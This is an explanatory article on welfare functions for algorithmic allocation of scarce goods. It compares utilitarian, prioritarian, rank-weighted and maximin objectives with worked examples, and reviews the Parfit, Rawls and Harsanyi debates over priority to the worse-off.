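# Prioritarian and Rawlsian welfare objectives in algorithmic allocation

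## How an allocation rule depends on the welfare it maximises

Public agencies, hospitals and charities often have fewer cash grants, training places or donor organs than people who could use them, and many now use an algorithm to help choose the recipients. The algorithm works from recorded characteristics, such as age, schooling or past earnings, and its designers set it to maximise some measure of welfare. The measure is usually the sum or average of everyone's outcomes, which economists call utilitarian welfare. Under this measure, an extra unit of income counts the same whoever receives it. A planner can instead give more weight to people who are badly off. Under a prioritarian objective, a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Under a Rawlsian objective, named after the American political philosopher John Rawls, only the welfare of the worst-off person or group counts.

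A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's outcomes into one number, so that a planner can rank policies by it. The choice of function is a value judgement, so data cannot settle it. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's view that economists may legitimately work out the consequences of value judgements "whether or not they are shared by the theorist". Manski writes that economists have mostly assumed a utilitarian sum. Convenience is part of the reason, because a utilitarian planner needs to learn much less from the data than other planners do, as Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) point out in *Equality-minded treatment choice*.

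### The allocation problem

The treatment is the good being allocated. Each candidate has observed characteristics X and two potential outcomes: Y(1) if they receive the treatment and Y(0) if they do not. Their gain from treatment is Y(1) − Y(0). No one can observe this gain for any one person, because only one of the two outcomes occurs.

An allocation rule, or policy, is a function π that maps each value of X to 1 (treat) or 0 (do not treat). Under the rule, a person's outcome is

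Y(π) = π(X) · Y(1) + (1 − π(X)) · Y(0).

A budget limits how many people the planner can treat, and legal and administrative constraints further limit who can be chosen. Sun (2024) notes in *Empirical welfare maximisation with constraints* that the people who benefit most in an experiment may not match any available eligibility rule, such as an income threshold.

In this example, a charity has one grant and three applicants, and it knows what each applicant's income would be with and without the grant. The grant would raise A's income from 4 to 5, B's from 9 to 16, and C's from 64 to 74, so the poorest applicant would gain least and the richest would gain most. The table gives the incomes that follow from each choice and the resulting welfare under five formulas, which the following pages define.

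| Grant goes to | Incomes of A, B, C | Sum | Sum of square roots | Sum with rank weights 5, 3, 1 | Mean of the poorest two | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nobody | 4, 9, 64 | 77 | 13.00 | 111 | 6.5 | 4 |
| A | 5, 9, 64 | 78 | 13.24 | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 4, 16, 64 | 84 | 14.00 | 132 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 4, 9, 74 | 87 | 13.60 | 121 | 6.5 | 4 |

### What a utilitarian planner has to know

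A utilitarian planner maximises the average outcome, or equivalently the sum if the population is fixed. In the example, the planner gives the grant to C, whose gain of 10 is the largest.

Real planners do not know individual gains, but for this objective they do not need them. Write τ(x) for the average gain among people with characteristics x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Statisticians call this the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. Taking the average of Y(π) and rearranging gives

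E[Y(π)] = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X) · τ(X)].

The first term is the same under every rule, so the planner can only affect the second, which contains nothing about people's outcomes except τ. Two groups with the same CATE are therefore interchangeable, even if one is destitute and the other comfortable. Without a budget limit, the best rule treats everyone whose τ(x) is above zero. With a limited budget and equal costs, the planner treats people in descending order of τ(x) until the money runs out. Opocher (2026) notes in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of this literature, that when no constraint links different kinds of people, the problem splits into a separate comparison for each kind.

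Many agencies instead use "risk-based targeting", which Sharma and Wilder (2024) describe in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*. A model predicts only Y(0), and the people with the worst predictions come first. Agencies have used this method to direct humanitarian aid, homelessness services and early help for struggling pupils. It is attractive because they can fit the model using only records from before the programme. In the example, risk-based targeting sends the grant to A. But ranking by need is not a welfare function. If the grant did nothing for A, an agency that ranks by Y(0) would still give it to A, and no planner who maximised any of the objectives below would have a reason to.

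### A concave function of each outcome

A prioritarian planner also maximises a sum, but transforms each outcome before adding:

W = Σ f(yᵢ), where f is increasing and concave.

A concave f rises more and more slowly, so a unit of gain adds more to W when it goes to someone with little. In *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment*, Zambrano (2024) distinguishes the utilitarian ranking, where f is a straight line, from a prioritarian one, where f is strictly concave. When f is the square root, the grant adds 0.24 to welfare if it goes to A, 1.00 if it goes to B and 0.60 if it goes to C, so B gets it.

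How steeply the welfare weights fall is the planner's inequality aversion. The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a family of functions in 1970 that has a single dial for it:

f(y) = y^(1−ε) / (1 − ε), or log y when ε = 1.

Setting ε to 0 gives the plain sum, and ε = 1/2 gives the square root. The case ε = 1 is also called Nash welfare, because maximising a sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product of everyone's outcomes. In the example, C gets the grant when ε is below about 0.2, and B gets it from there until ε is just short of 2. At ε = 2 the gains are 0.0500 for A and 0.0486 for B, so A narrowly gets the grant, and A also gets it at every higher value. B is therefore the choice under a wide range of ethical views, while C is the choice only if the decision-maker is nearly indifferent to inequality.

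Maximising the average of f(Y) instead of the average of Y is a mild change statistically. *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (2026) shows that a planner can relabel f(Y) as the outcome, after which welfare is again a plain average and all the utilitarian methods apply. The planner then needs the average effect on f(Y) among people with the same X, and the CATE for Y is not enough. For example, suppose f is the square root, everyone in one group would go from 9 to 16, and everyone in another would go from 64 to 71. Both groups have an average gain of 7 in Y, but their gains in f(Y) are 1.00 and 0.43.

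### Transfers and representative income

Economists' standard test for whether a welfare function favours equality is the Pigou-Dalton principle of transfers. It requires that moving income from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without changing who ranks above whom, always counts as an improvement. Moving one unit from C to A before any grant changes incomes from 4, 9, 64 to 5, 9, 63. The sum stays at 77, so a utilitarian is indifferent, but the sum of square roots rises from 13.00 to 13.17. The sum of f(income) also rises for any other strictly concave f.

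The sum of square roots is a hard number to interpret, and economists often convert it into a representative income: the income which, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. The formula undoes the transformation after averaging:

representative income = f⁻¹( (1/n) Σ f(yᵢ) ).

If B gets the grant, the average of the square roots is 14/3, and squaring that gives a representative income of 21.8. If C gets it, representative income is 20.6. The ordinary averages are 28 and 29, so a planner with square-root preferences chooses B, giving up one unit of average income to raise representative income by 1.2 units. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains that Atkinson's measure of inequality is the gap between mean and representative income as a share of the mean. Here it is 22% if B gets the grant and 29% if C does. Atkinson called representative income "equally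 distributed equivalent" income. Aaberge and colleagues (2017) credit his 1970 article with changing how economists think about measuring inequality, and note that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969.

When the planner knows which distribution each policy will produce, f-values and representative incomes rank the policies identically, because one rises whenever the other does. Under uncertainty the rankings can differ. Zambrano gives a case with three people, two programmes and two possible states of the world, the first with probability two thirds. Programme a leads to incomes of 4, 6 and 5 in the first state and 2 each in the second. Programme b leads to incomes of 3, 8 and 10 in the first state and 1 each in the second. The planner uses logarithms, so representative income is the geometric mean. Its expected value is higher for b (4.48) than for a (3.95),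 but the expected average of the logarithms is higher for a (1.29) than for b (1.22). Both calculations reflect the same view of inequality, but averaging logarithms across states adds an aversion to risk that the planner may not have, so Zambrano recommends working with representative incomes.

### Weights that depend on rank

Another way to favour the worse-off is to leave outcomes as they are and weight them by position. Order people from poorest to richest and compute

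W = Σ ω(rankᵢ) · yᵢ, with weights that fall as rank rises.

This is rank-dependent welfare. The best-known version is the Gini social welfare function, in which the weight at relative rank t (0 for the poorest, 1 for the richest) is 2(1 − t). For three people the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, which the table shows as 5, 3 and 1. The grant adds 5 to the weighted total if it goes to A, 21 if it goes to B and 10 if it goes to C, so B gets it again. Kitagawa and Tetenov note that this welfare equals the average outcome times one minus the Gini coefficient, the most familiar index of inequality. If B gets the grant, welfare is 28 × (1 − 0.476), or about 14.7, which matches the weighted total of 132 divided by 9.

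The extended Gini family also has a parameter, k, and raising it puts more weight on the worst-off. The weight at rank t is (k − 1)(1 − t)^(k−2), so k = 2 gives the plain average and k = 3 the standard Gini. B narrowly keeps the grant at k = 6 and loses it to A at k = 7. Kitagawa and Tetenov's statistical guarantees require a finite weight on the lowest rank, which excludes functions that come very close to the Rawlsian one.

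Rank weights and concave functions agree about B, but the value of a gain depends on the person's income under a concave function and on their position relative to others under rank weights. If C's income went from 640 to 650 instead of from 64 to 74, the gain in square roots would shrink from 0.60 to 0.20, while the rank-weighted gain would still be 10 because C would still be the richest of three. With rank weights, unlike with concave sums, the planner cannot decide for each kind of person separately, because a person's rank depends on what everyone else ends up with.

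### The poorest fraction and the poorest person

Fan, Qi and Xu (2025), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, propose maximising the average outcome of the poorest fraction α of the population. If Q(t) is the outcome at relative rank t under the policy, this worst-off-fraction welfare is

W = (1/α) ∫ Q(t) dt, with t running from 0 to α.

The mean outcome of the poorest fraction α of the population equals the utilitarian average when α = 1 and approaches the lowest outcome as α shrinks towards 0. In the example, α = 2/3 gives the mean of the poorest two people, and B gets the grant. Treating each person as a third of the population lets α take any value between 0 and 1. A then gets the grant when α is below about 0.38, B when it is between 0.38 and 0.9, and C when it is above 0.9.

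The transfer principle holds only in part here. Everyone in the poorest fraction has the same weight and everyone else has none, so a transfer improves welfare only if it goes from someone outside that fraction to someone inside it. With α = 2/3, moving a unit from B to A leaves the mean of the poorest two at 6.5. Fan and colleagues still prefer this objective to maximising a single quantile, such as the income at the tenth percentile, because a quantile does not reflect how badly off the people below it are. In the example, a planner who maximised the median would give B the grant even if A's income fell to zero.

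Maximin welfare is the limiting case:

W = min(y₁, …, yₙ).

Only a grant to A raises the minimum income, from 4 to 5, so maximin gives the grant to A, though B would gain seven times as much. Maximin leaves many ties. If the grant could not help A, the minimum would stay at 4 whether B or C received it, and a maximin planner would have no reason to choose either, or to hand out the grant at all. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the income of the next worst-off person, then the next. The second-lowest income is 16 if B gets the grant and 9 if C does, so leximin gives it to B.

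*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) places utilitarian and egalitarian (maximin) welfare at the two ends of a spectrum, with prioritarian ideas between them. Both the power family and the Gini family include the two ends as special cases. The objectives become harder to use in practice towards the maximin end. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes drawbacks on both sides. A sum cannot distinguish a society where half the people have welfare 1 and half have 0 from one where everybody has 0.5. But a single person with welfare 0 reduces both the minimum and the Nash product to 0, whatever everyone else's welfare is. An estimate of either from a sample can therefore depend on one observation, which may be a recording error.

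### Weights for groups, and two layers of choice

Sometimes a planner wants to favour people for what they are and not for where they end up: households with small children, say, or residents of a neglected region. The natural objective is a group-weighted sum,

W = Σ w(xᵢ) · yᵢ,

in which the welfare weight w depends on characteristics that the treatment does not change. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) uses this form, with each household's utility multiplied by a weight for its characteristics. The planner then sorts people by w(x) · τ(x), so the CATE is again sufficient. Weights of this kind make the trade-off explicit. For A to get the grant, A's weight must be more than ten times C's and more than seven times B's. They also give up a property that Kitagawa and Tetenov call anonymity, under which swapping the outcomes of two people leaves welfare unchanged. All the earlier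 formulas have it.

Sharma and Wilder combine the two ideas by making a person's weight rise exponentially with their percentile of predicted need. Because the weights don't change with the policy, the calculation is as simple as for any weighted sum.

Once groups enter, the planner has two decisions to make, and it is easy to make one of them without noticing. One is how to summarise outcomes inside a group; the resulting number is the group's within-group welfare. The other is how to combine the groups' numbers. Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, define the welfare of group s as the average gain the rule brings its members:

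Wₛ(π) = E[ (Y(1) − Y(0)) · π(X, S) | S = s ].

Adding these up across the population weights each group by its size, so a small minority has little influence on which rule comes out best. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, write the two layers as one formula,

W = Σ p(g) · φ( U(g) ),

where p(g) is the group's share of the population, U(g) its average utility and φ a concave function. This is prioritarian between groups and utilitarian inside them. Applying φ to each person instead would be prioritarian throughout. With ever stronger concavity, they note, the individual version approaches Rawls's concern with the most disadvantaged person.

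How a planner summarises incomes within groups can change who gets the grant. Suppose A and C are in one group and B is alone in another. The average incomes are 34 and 9, so a planner who averages within groups and applies maximin between them gives the grant to B. If the planner still applies maximin between groups but summarises each by its poorest member, the figures are 4 and 9, and the grant goes to A. A is the poorest person of all, but the group average hid this because C's income is much higher.

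Labels in the fairness literature do not always show which layer an author has in mind. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes maximin as raising the expected utility of the worst-off group, which is an average inside each group, and calls the corresponding criterion "prioritarian". Such a criterion does not protect a poor person in a prosperous group. Manski makes the same point about equality of opportunity, observing that equality between races is compatible with extreme inequality among the members of each race. For some inequality indices, overall inequality is exactly the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher and colleagues, 2018) computes the between-group part by giving every person their group's average, and the within-group part as a weighted sum of the inequality inside each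 group. A rule that shrinks the between-group part can enlarge the within-group part.

### Judging a rule before anyone uses it

A planner with data from a randomised trial can estimate how a rule would perform without putting it into practice. Suppose a trial gave a training place to one applicant in four, at random, and an agency is considering a rule that trains everybody without a school diploma and nobody else. The trained people without a diploma and the untrained people with one happened to receive what the rule prescribes. The agency uses their outcomes to estimate the rule's results, leaving out everyone else and giving more weight to the people it keeps to make up for those it left out. Each trained person without a diploma had a one-in-four chance of being trained and so counts four times. Each untrained person with a diploma had a three-in-four chance of not being trained and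 so counts 4/3 times.

In symbols, let Tᵢ be 1 if participant i got the treatment and e(Xᵢ) the chance that the trial gave it. For n participants the estimate is

Ŵ(π) = (1/n) Σ [ π(Xᵢ) · Tᵢ · Yᵢ / e(Xᵢ) + (1 − π(Xᵢ)) · (1 − Tᵢ) · Yᵢ / (1 − e(Xᵢ)) ].

Averaged over repeated trials, the reweighted mean outcome equals the true mean outcome under the rule, because randomisation makes the people kept in the estimate representative of everyone with the same characteristics. For a prioritarian sum, the planner replaces Yᵢ with f(Yᵢ). For rank weights or a poorest fraction, the planner uses the same reweighting to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes under the rule, then applies the welfare formula to that distribution.

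Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, use the estimated welfare to choose a rule by computing it for every rule in a permitted class and picking the rule with the highest estimate. They call this empirical welfare maximisation. The chosen rule's regret is the welfare lost by using it instead of the best rule in the class. The rule with the highest estimate in a sample has usually benefited from chance, so its estimated welfare in that sample tends to be too high. Partly for this reason, Sharma and Wilder score their rules on separate test data.

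### What the outcome stands for

All these formulas use a number to represent how well off each person is, and in practice that number is a measured outcome. In the five trials that Sharma and Wilder reanalyse, the outcomes are household spending, a year's income, throat pain four hours after surgery, headache severity after a year, and kindergarten test scores. Fan and colleagues state the usual assumption behind using the measured outcome as welfare, which is that each person's utility is linear in it. This is hard to believe for money, since an extra 100 dollars surely matters more to a poor household than to a rich one.

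A utilitarian who believes that well-being grows with the square root of income also gives the grant to B. The utilitarian and the prioritarian use the same formula for different reasons. The utilitarian believes that extra money does less for people who already have more, while the prioritarian gives more moral weight to gains for the worse off. The two views cannot be distinguished from income data alone. A planner who holds both should apply a concave function twice, first to convert income into well-being and then to give priority to people with less well-being.

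The problem is worse for outcomes with no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every score on a test changes nothing about what the pupils know. But if the three applicants' numbers are treated as test scores and 100 is added to each, the gains in square roots become 0.05, 0.33 and 0.38, so C now comes first. The rank weights still favour B, with the same gains as before, because adding a constant to everyone's score does not change the differences between scores. Zambrano's formulas apply to any measure that is comparable between people. For income, he suggests adjusting for the parts of life that money does not capture and using the resulting "equivalent income", which requires someone to decide how much income a year of bad health is worth.

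## Why give the worse-off more weight: the arguments and the replies

Thomas Nagel imagined a parent with two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. The family could move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Nagel stipulated that the suburb would benefit the healthy child substantially more than the city would benefit the disabled one. He still thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, though he added that other considerations could outweigh this urgency. Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995) starts from this case to set out the view now called prioritarianism.

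Suppose the city would leave the healthy child at a well-being of 60 and the disabled child at 25, while the suburb would leave them at 75 and 20. The healthy child gains 15 from the suburb, three times what the disabled child gains from the city. A utilitarian parent chooses the suburb because its total is 95 rather than 85. A maximin parent chooses the city because the worse-off child has 25 there rather than 20. A parent who uses a power function with inequality aversion ε is indifferent at ε = 1, because 60 × 25 and 75 × 20 are both 1,500, and chooses the city only above that. Square roots (ε = 1/2) still favour the suburb. With these figures, a parent needs more than a slight preference for the worse-off to agree with Nagel.

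### Money and well-being

The figures above measure well-being, and Parfit stipulates that each extra unit is an equal benefit whoever receives it. Without that stipulation, the case would not distinguish prioritarians from utilitarians. Utilitarians accept that money has diminishing marginal utility, so they favour poor recipients when, and because, those recipients would gain more. Prioritarians can favour them even when they would gain less, because they hold that, in Parfit's words, "utility has diminishing marginal moral importance".

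Diminishing marginal utility and priority to the worse-off usually favour the same person, but diminishing marginal utility is an empirical generalisation with exceptions. A training course may do little for the people furthest from work and a lot for those who nearly have a job. A utilitarian agency would then train the people who nearly have a job. A prioritarian agency might not, because it gives the worse-off extra weight on moral grounds, regardless of how much the training helps them.

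A planner can hold both beliefs, and for power functions it is easy to see how they combine. If well-being is y^(1−a), with a below 1, and the planner then applies inequality aversion b to well-being, the overall inequality aversion for income is given by

1 − ε = (1 − a)(1 − b).

If a and b are both 1/2, ε is 3/4. So an ε chosen for incomes combines a factual claim about what money does for people (a) with a moral claim about whose well-being matters more (b). Evidence about the effects of money could change a planner's choice of a, but not of b.

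Writing about algorithms tends to blur the distinction between prioritarianism and diminishing marginal utility. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) defines prioritarian allocation in terms of resources, so that the more a person already has, the lower the moral value of giving them more. A utilitarian who believes in diminishing marginal utility could follow the same rule.

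Some sceptics doubt that the extra moral weight means anything. They say that if helping a badly-off person improves the outcome more, perhaps the benefit was just larger. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) assumes, without trying to prove it, that the size of a benefit and its contribution to the value of the outcome are different things. He points out that the doubt would equally undermine egalitarian views. In practice, a planner needs a scale of well-being that does not already include the priority, or the worse-off will get the extra weight twice.

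### Rawls's argument and its scope

John Rawls gave the worst-off absolute priority, but only when judging a society's basic institutions. In *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, revised from the 1971 edition), he asks which principles free and rational people would agree on if they chose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, status, intelligence, strength or conception of a good life. He calls this imaginary situation the original position. He regards the agreement as fair because no one can tailor the principles to their own advantage.

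*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist John Harsanyi's (1975) critical review of Rawls's book, sets out the next steps in the argument. The people in the original position might turn out to be anyone, including the worst-off. Rawls objects to their assigning probabilities to this without evidence. He also thinks a cautious choice is easier to justify to others, including one's descendants. So the people in the original position judge each possible society by its worst-off position and arrive at what Rawls calls the difference principle, under which social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

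Rawls later offered a defence that depends less on caution. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) discusses the version in Rawls's *Justice as Fairness*, which appeals to reciprocity and starts from an equal division of income and wealth. On this view, people should gain more than an equal share only in ways that also benefit those with less. *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) had already called the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty and the maximin criterion for distribution "two very different things". Showing that the maximin rule is a foolish way to choose under uncertainty therefore does not, on its own, refute the distributive criterion.

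In the same 1974 article, Rawls limits the criterion in a way that matters a great deal for algorithms. In a passage that Harsanyi quotes, he says he did not mean it for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students: "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle." In his book, he likewise restricts his principles to the "basic structure" of society, meaning the constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, and warns that principles suited to this structure may not work for private associations or smaller groups.

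Das (2022) writes in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* that algorithms mostly maximise utilitarian welfare, and sometimes "Rawlsian (max-min)" or Nash welfare, because computer science took its measures from economics. He separates theories of global justice, such as Rawls's, from "local justice", the political theorist Jon Elster's term for how particular institutions hand out organs, school places or shelter beds. An algorithm that ranks patients for a scarce drug is a case of local justice, very close to Rawls's own example of the doctor.

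Most "Rawlsian" algorithms use a formula similar to Rawls's, but his argument for it does not apply to them. The formula also differs from his principle. Parfit notes that the difference principle operates alongside requirements of equal liberty and equality of opportunity, and that it concerns a representative member of the worst-off group, not the single worst-off individual. An algorithm that raises the average outcome of the worst-off group is therefore closer to Rawls than one that raises the lowest individual outcome. An algorithm that helped set a country's whole system of taxes and transfers would be closest. In other settings, a designer who wants to use maximin has to give a separate reason for it.

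Parfit also finds three different answers in Rawls's book to the question of what to do when a gain to a better-off person neither helps nor harms the worst-off. Programmers have to settle the same question. In one passage Rawls prefers equality, in another he is indifferent, and in a third he favours the gain. Parfit takes the last as Rawls's real view, since people behind the veil might turn out to be the ones who gain. On that reading, Rawls supports leximin.

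### Equality, priority and levelling down

Someone might side with Nagel because they think inequality between the children is bad in itself, a view Parfit calls telic egalitarianism. His levelling-down objection is that, on this view, removing inequality is always in one way an improvement, even when the better-off lose and nobody gains. For example, blinding everyone who can see would be in one way better, though it would help no blind person. In Kuppler and colleagues' example with resources, a strict egalitarian prefers one unit each to a split of 1 and 10. Similarly, an algorithmic rule that only minimises the gap between two groups can meet its target by withholding a treatment from the group that would benefit more.

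Some egalitarians accept the consequence. The philosopher Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, agrees that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some are, but adds that equality is not all that matters. He argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians need not give up or seriously revise their view. One of his arguments appeals to desert. It seems bad if the worst murderers fare better than saints, even if this is bad for none of them, so an outcome can apparently be worse without being worse for anyone. Parfit thinks the levelling down objection has great force but is not decisive.

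Under Parfit's alternative, the priority view, the weight a person gets depends on how badly off they are in absolute terms. He compares the worse-off to climbers at high altitude, who would struggle to breathe just as much if nobody stood lower down. A prioritarian sees nothing good in levelling down, because it benefits no one.

The welfare formulas divide in the same way. A sum of concave functions depends only on people's absolute levels, so it is prioritarian. Rank weights depend on how people compare with one another, so they are egalitarian in structure. However, Gini welfare falls when someone is made worse off and no one gains, because every person has a positive weight. Levelling down can reduce the Gini coefficient, but the fall in the average outweighs this. This matches what Parfit calls moderate egalitarianism, the view that levelling down is better in one way but worse overall.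 A planner who uses rank weights therefore avoids the strongest form of the levelling-down objection, but must believe that other people's positions affect how much a gain matters.

Parfit's "Divided World" tests that belief. Two populations live on opposite sides of an ocean that nobody has crossed. In one scenario, half the people are at 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140. Someone who prefers the second cannot be worried about envy or domination, since neither population knows that the other exists. Parfit thinks concern for the people at 100 explains the preference more plausibly than the badness of a gap that affects no one.

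Prioritarians still have to decide whether to measure how badly off people are over their whole lives or at the time they receive a benefit. In Parfit's example of this distinction, Ruth is suffering now but has had a better life than Jane, who is happy now. If we can only either reduce Ruth's suffering or give Jane a slightly larger benefit, whole-life prioritarians would help Jane, while temporal prioritarians would help Ruth. Allocation systems often default to people's current situation, since the data usually contain one year's income or a current health score and little about the rest of a person's life.

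### Harsanyi's case for the sum

Harsanyi had used the idea of choosing without knowing one's place in articles of 1953 and 1955, before Rawls published his version. He came to the opposite conclusion. Suppose an impartial person compares two societies of n people, believing that they have the same chance, 1/n, of being anyone in each. If they maximise expected utility, they rank each society by

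(1/n) · u₁ + (1/n) · u₂ + … + (1/n) · uₙ,

which is average utility. Harsanyi says that the equal chances can also stand for a moral principle: everyone's interests get the same weight from the start.

Harsanyi thinks people cannot avoid using probabilities. Someone offered a choice between $100 if a candidate wins and $100 if the candidate loses has to pick one, and the pick reveals which result they treat as at least as likely as the other. A person who follows maximin behaves as though the worst case were nearly certain. Harsanyi's example is a New Yorker choosing between a dull local job and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Maximin rules out the Chicago job however small the chance of a crash.

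Rawls objected that utilities derived from choices between gambles express attitudes to risk, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi answered that these utilities show how much people care about things. For example, somebody who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 values the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5.

A deeper reply, from Parfit following Rawls, is that utilitarianism is roughly self-interested choice combined with impartiality, so a thought experiment built from those two parts can give it little support. Suppose a policy imposes a great burden on you to give small benefits to many people who are much better off. The planner could say that you would have accepted the policy if you had had an equal chance of being anyone. But you never had that chance, and Parfit thinks you could reasonably reject the justification.

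### The antibiotic and the mathematics lessons

Harsanyi's best-known objections to maximin are about allocation. In one, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while Patient B has terminal cancer and would live a few more months with the drug. Harsanyi says that the difference principle requires giving the drug to B, who is worse off, but that common sense favors giving it to A.

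Apart from the question of scope, Harsanyi's example is an objection to ranking people by their condition before treatment. Many agencies do this, but maximising the worst final outcome does not require it. Suppose both patients are 40 and each will die now without the drug. If A gets it, A lives to 80 and B dies at 40. If B gets it, A dies at 40 and B a few months later. The shortest life is 40 years in both cases, so maximin applied to length of life is indifferent, and leximin gives the drug to A. Harsanyi's conclusion that maximin favours B follows if B counts as worse off because of the cancer, whatever happens next.

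Harsanyi's other example is harder to answer. A society can use spare, indivisible resources either to teach higher mathematics to A, who has exceptional talent and longs to learn, or to give remedial training to B, who has a severe learning disability and might learn to tie shoelaces. B is worse off under either choice, so maximin requires the society to fund B's training however little it achieves. Rawls connected this kind of priority with Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi replies that denying B the money does not use B as a means to anything, and that if it did, denying A the money would wrong A in the same way and more seriously.

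The best reply on behalf of the worse-off is to replace maximin with prioritarianism, which gives B's small gain extra weight but not unlimited weight, so a large enough gain to A wins. Rawls's own reply was about scale, and Harsanyi called it "singularly inept". Harsanyi asked how many people it takes before different moral principles apply, and pointed out that a whole country has to decide whether its doctors should concentrate on the patients who would benefit most or on the most hopelessly ill. Rawls's limit is better understood as one on the type of institution. He singled out the basic structure because its effects on people's lives are "so profound and present from the start". But a national health system might well count as part of that structure, and Rawls admits that the concept is somewhat vague. Das's local institutions, such as a single hospital or shelter, are more clearly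 outside it.

Harsanyi still recommended maximin as an approximation in fields such as income taxation, because it requires fewer comparisons between people's utilities. The economist Kenneth Arrow likewise thought that Rawls's position did not differ sharply from a utilitarianism with modest assumptions about what planners can know. When the worst-off are also the people who gain most, maximin and utilitarianism give the good to the same people.

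### Many small gains against one large one

Finite weights avoid the shoelace problem but bring back another one, because enough small gains to better-off people can outweigh a large gain to someone worse off, however steep the function. Suppose a planner can raise one person from 10 to 50, or give one extra unit to each of a number of people at 80. With a plain sum, 41 small gains outweigh the large one. The number rises to 71 with square roots, 130 with logarithms and 519 with ε = 2. Parfit accepts this, and says that planners must use their judgement to decide how many small gains are enough.

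One of Parfit's cases makes giving the worse-off more weight look attractive. In one hell, fifteen people suffer agony for a hundred years each. In another, a billion people suffer it for one minute each, for a slightly greater total. Parfit thinks the first hell is clearly worse, which a prioritarian can explain and a utilitarian cannot. But if the second hell had enough additional people in it, a weighted sum would rank it as worse than the first, and many people would reject that ranking.

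Philosophers who refuse often turn to T. M. Scanlon, who asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. One way to apply this test is to compare people's complaints in pairs. The person at 10 stands to lose 40 units and each of the others only one, so the person at 10 takes priority, however many others there are. This method is harder to accept when the complaints are nearly equal, because it would also require saving one person from losing 40 units and letting a thousand people lose 39 each. For algorithms, the issue arises mostly when planners decide how widely to spread a budget, for example whether to fund a few intensive places or a short course for everyone.

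### Predictions and risk

So far we have assumed that the planner knows how well off each person will be. An algorithm only has predictions, so a prioritarian has to choose whether to weight final or expected well-being. Ex post priority applies the concave function to each person's well-being in each possible outcome, then averages across the outcomes. Ex ante priority first averages to get each person's expected well-being, then applies the function.

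Parfit's examples show how the two can disagree. Tom and Ted are strangers. One will be at 10 and the other at 80, and each is equally likely to be at 10. Option X raises whoever is at 10 to 20, and option Y raises whoever is at 80 to 91. The table uses square roots.

| Option | Final well-being of the two | Expected well-being of each | Ex ante: sum of roots of expected well-being | Ex post: expected sum of roots |
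| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 20 and 80 | 50 | 14.14 | 13.42 |
| Y | 10 and 91 | 50.5 | 14.21 | 12.70 |

Ex ante priority favors Y, and ex post priority favors X. This kind of choice arises routinely in algorithmic allocation, because an algorithm can't distinguish two applicants with identical records, even if one of them will fare badly.

The argument for Y is that it improves both men's prospects, so it seems odd to choose X, which is worse in expectation for everyone it affects. Parfit answers that "worse in expectation for everyone" is different from "worse for everyone". The planner knows that Y will leave one man at 10 when he could have been at 20, and not knowing his name makes no moral difference. The ex ante planner is also choosing something they are certain to think worse once they learn the facts, because the final distribution under Y has a lower sum of square roots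 than under X, whichever man turns out to be unlucky. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argue for deciding as one would with full information. Matthew Adler, an American legal scholar, takes a similar position in his 2012 book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*, applying the prioritarian function to final outcomes and rejecting the principle that whatever improves everyone's expectations must be better.

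A theorem in Harsanyi's 1955 article applies if a planner ranks policies by the expected value of a welfare function defined on outcomes, and agrees with the people affected whenever they share a preference between uncertain prospects. It implies that the function must be a weighted sum of their utilities. Anyone who applies a strictly concave function to well-being therefore has to give up one of these conditions. Ex post prioritarians give up the agreement with shared preferences, and ex ante prioritarians give up the expected-value ranking.

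Ex ante priority does have an advantage when a good is indivisible, because it favors a coin toss, which many people think is fairer. Suppose two people are both at 10 and one grant would raise either of them to 50. Tossing a coin gives each an expected 30, so the ex ante sum of square roots is 10.95, compared with 10.23 if the planner simply picks one of them. The ex post sum is 10.23 either way. But once the coin has landed, the expected levels are 50 and 10, and another toss would raise the ex ante sum to 10.95 again.

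Ex ante weights also depend on how well the algorithm can predict outcomes. If it has no information that distinguishes the applicants, they all have the same expected well-being and nobody gets priority. Ex ante and ex post weights converge as predictions improve, and they are the same when prediction is perfect. A designer can choose ex ante weights by accident, because they result from predicting each person's outcome and then applying a concave function to the prediction. Applying the function to the recorded outcomes before fitting the model gives ex post weights.

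### One person's gamble

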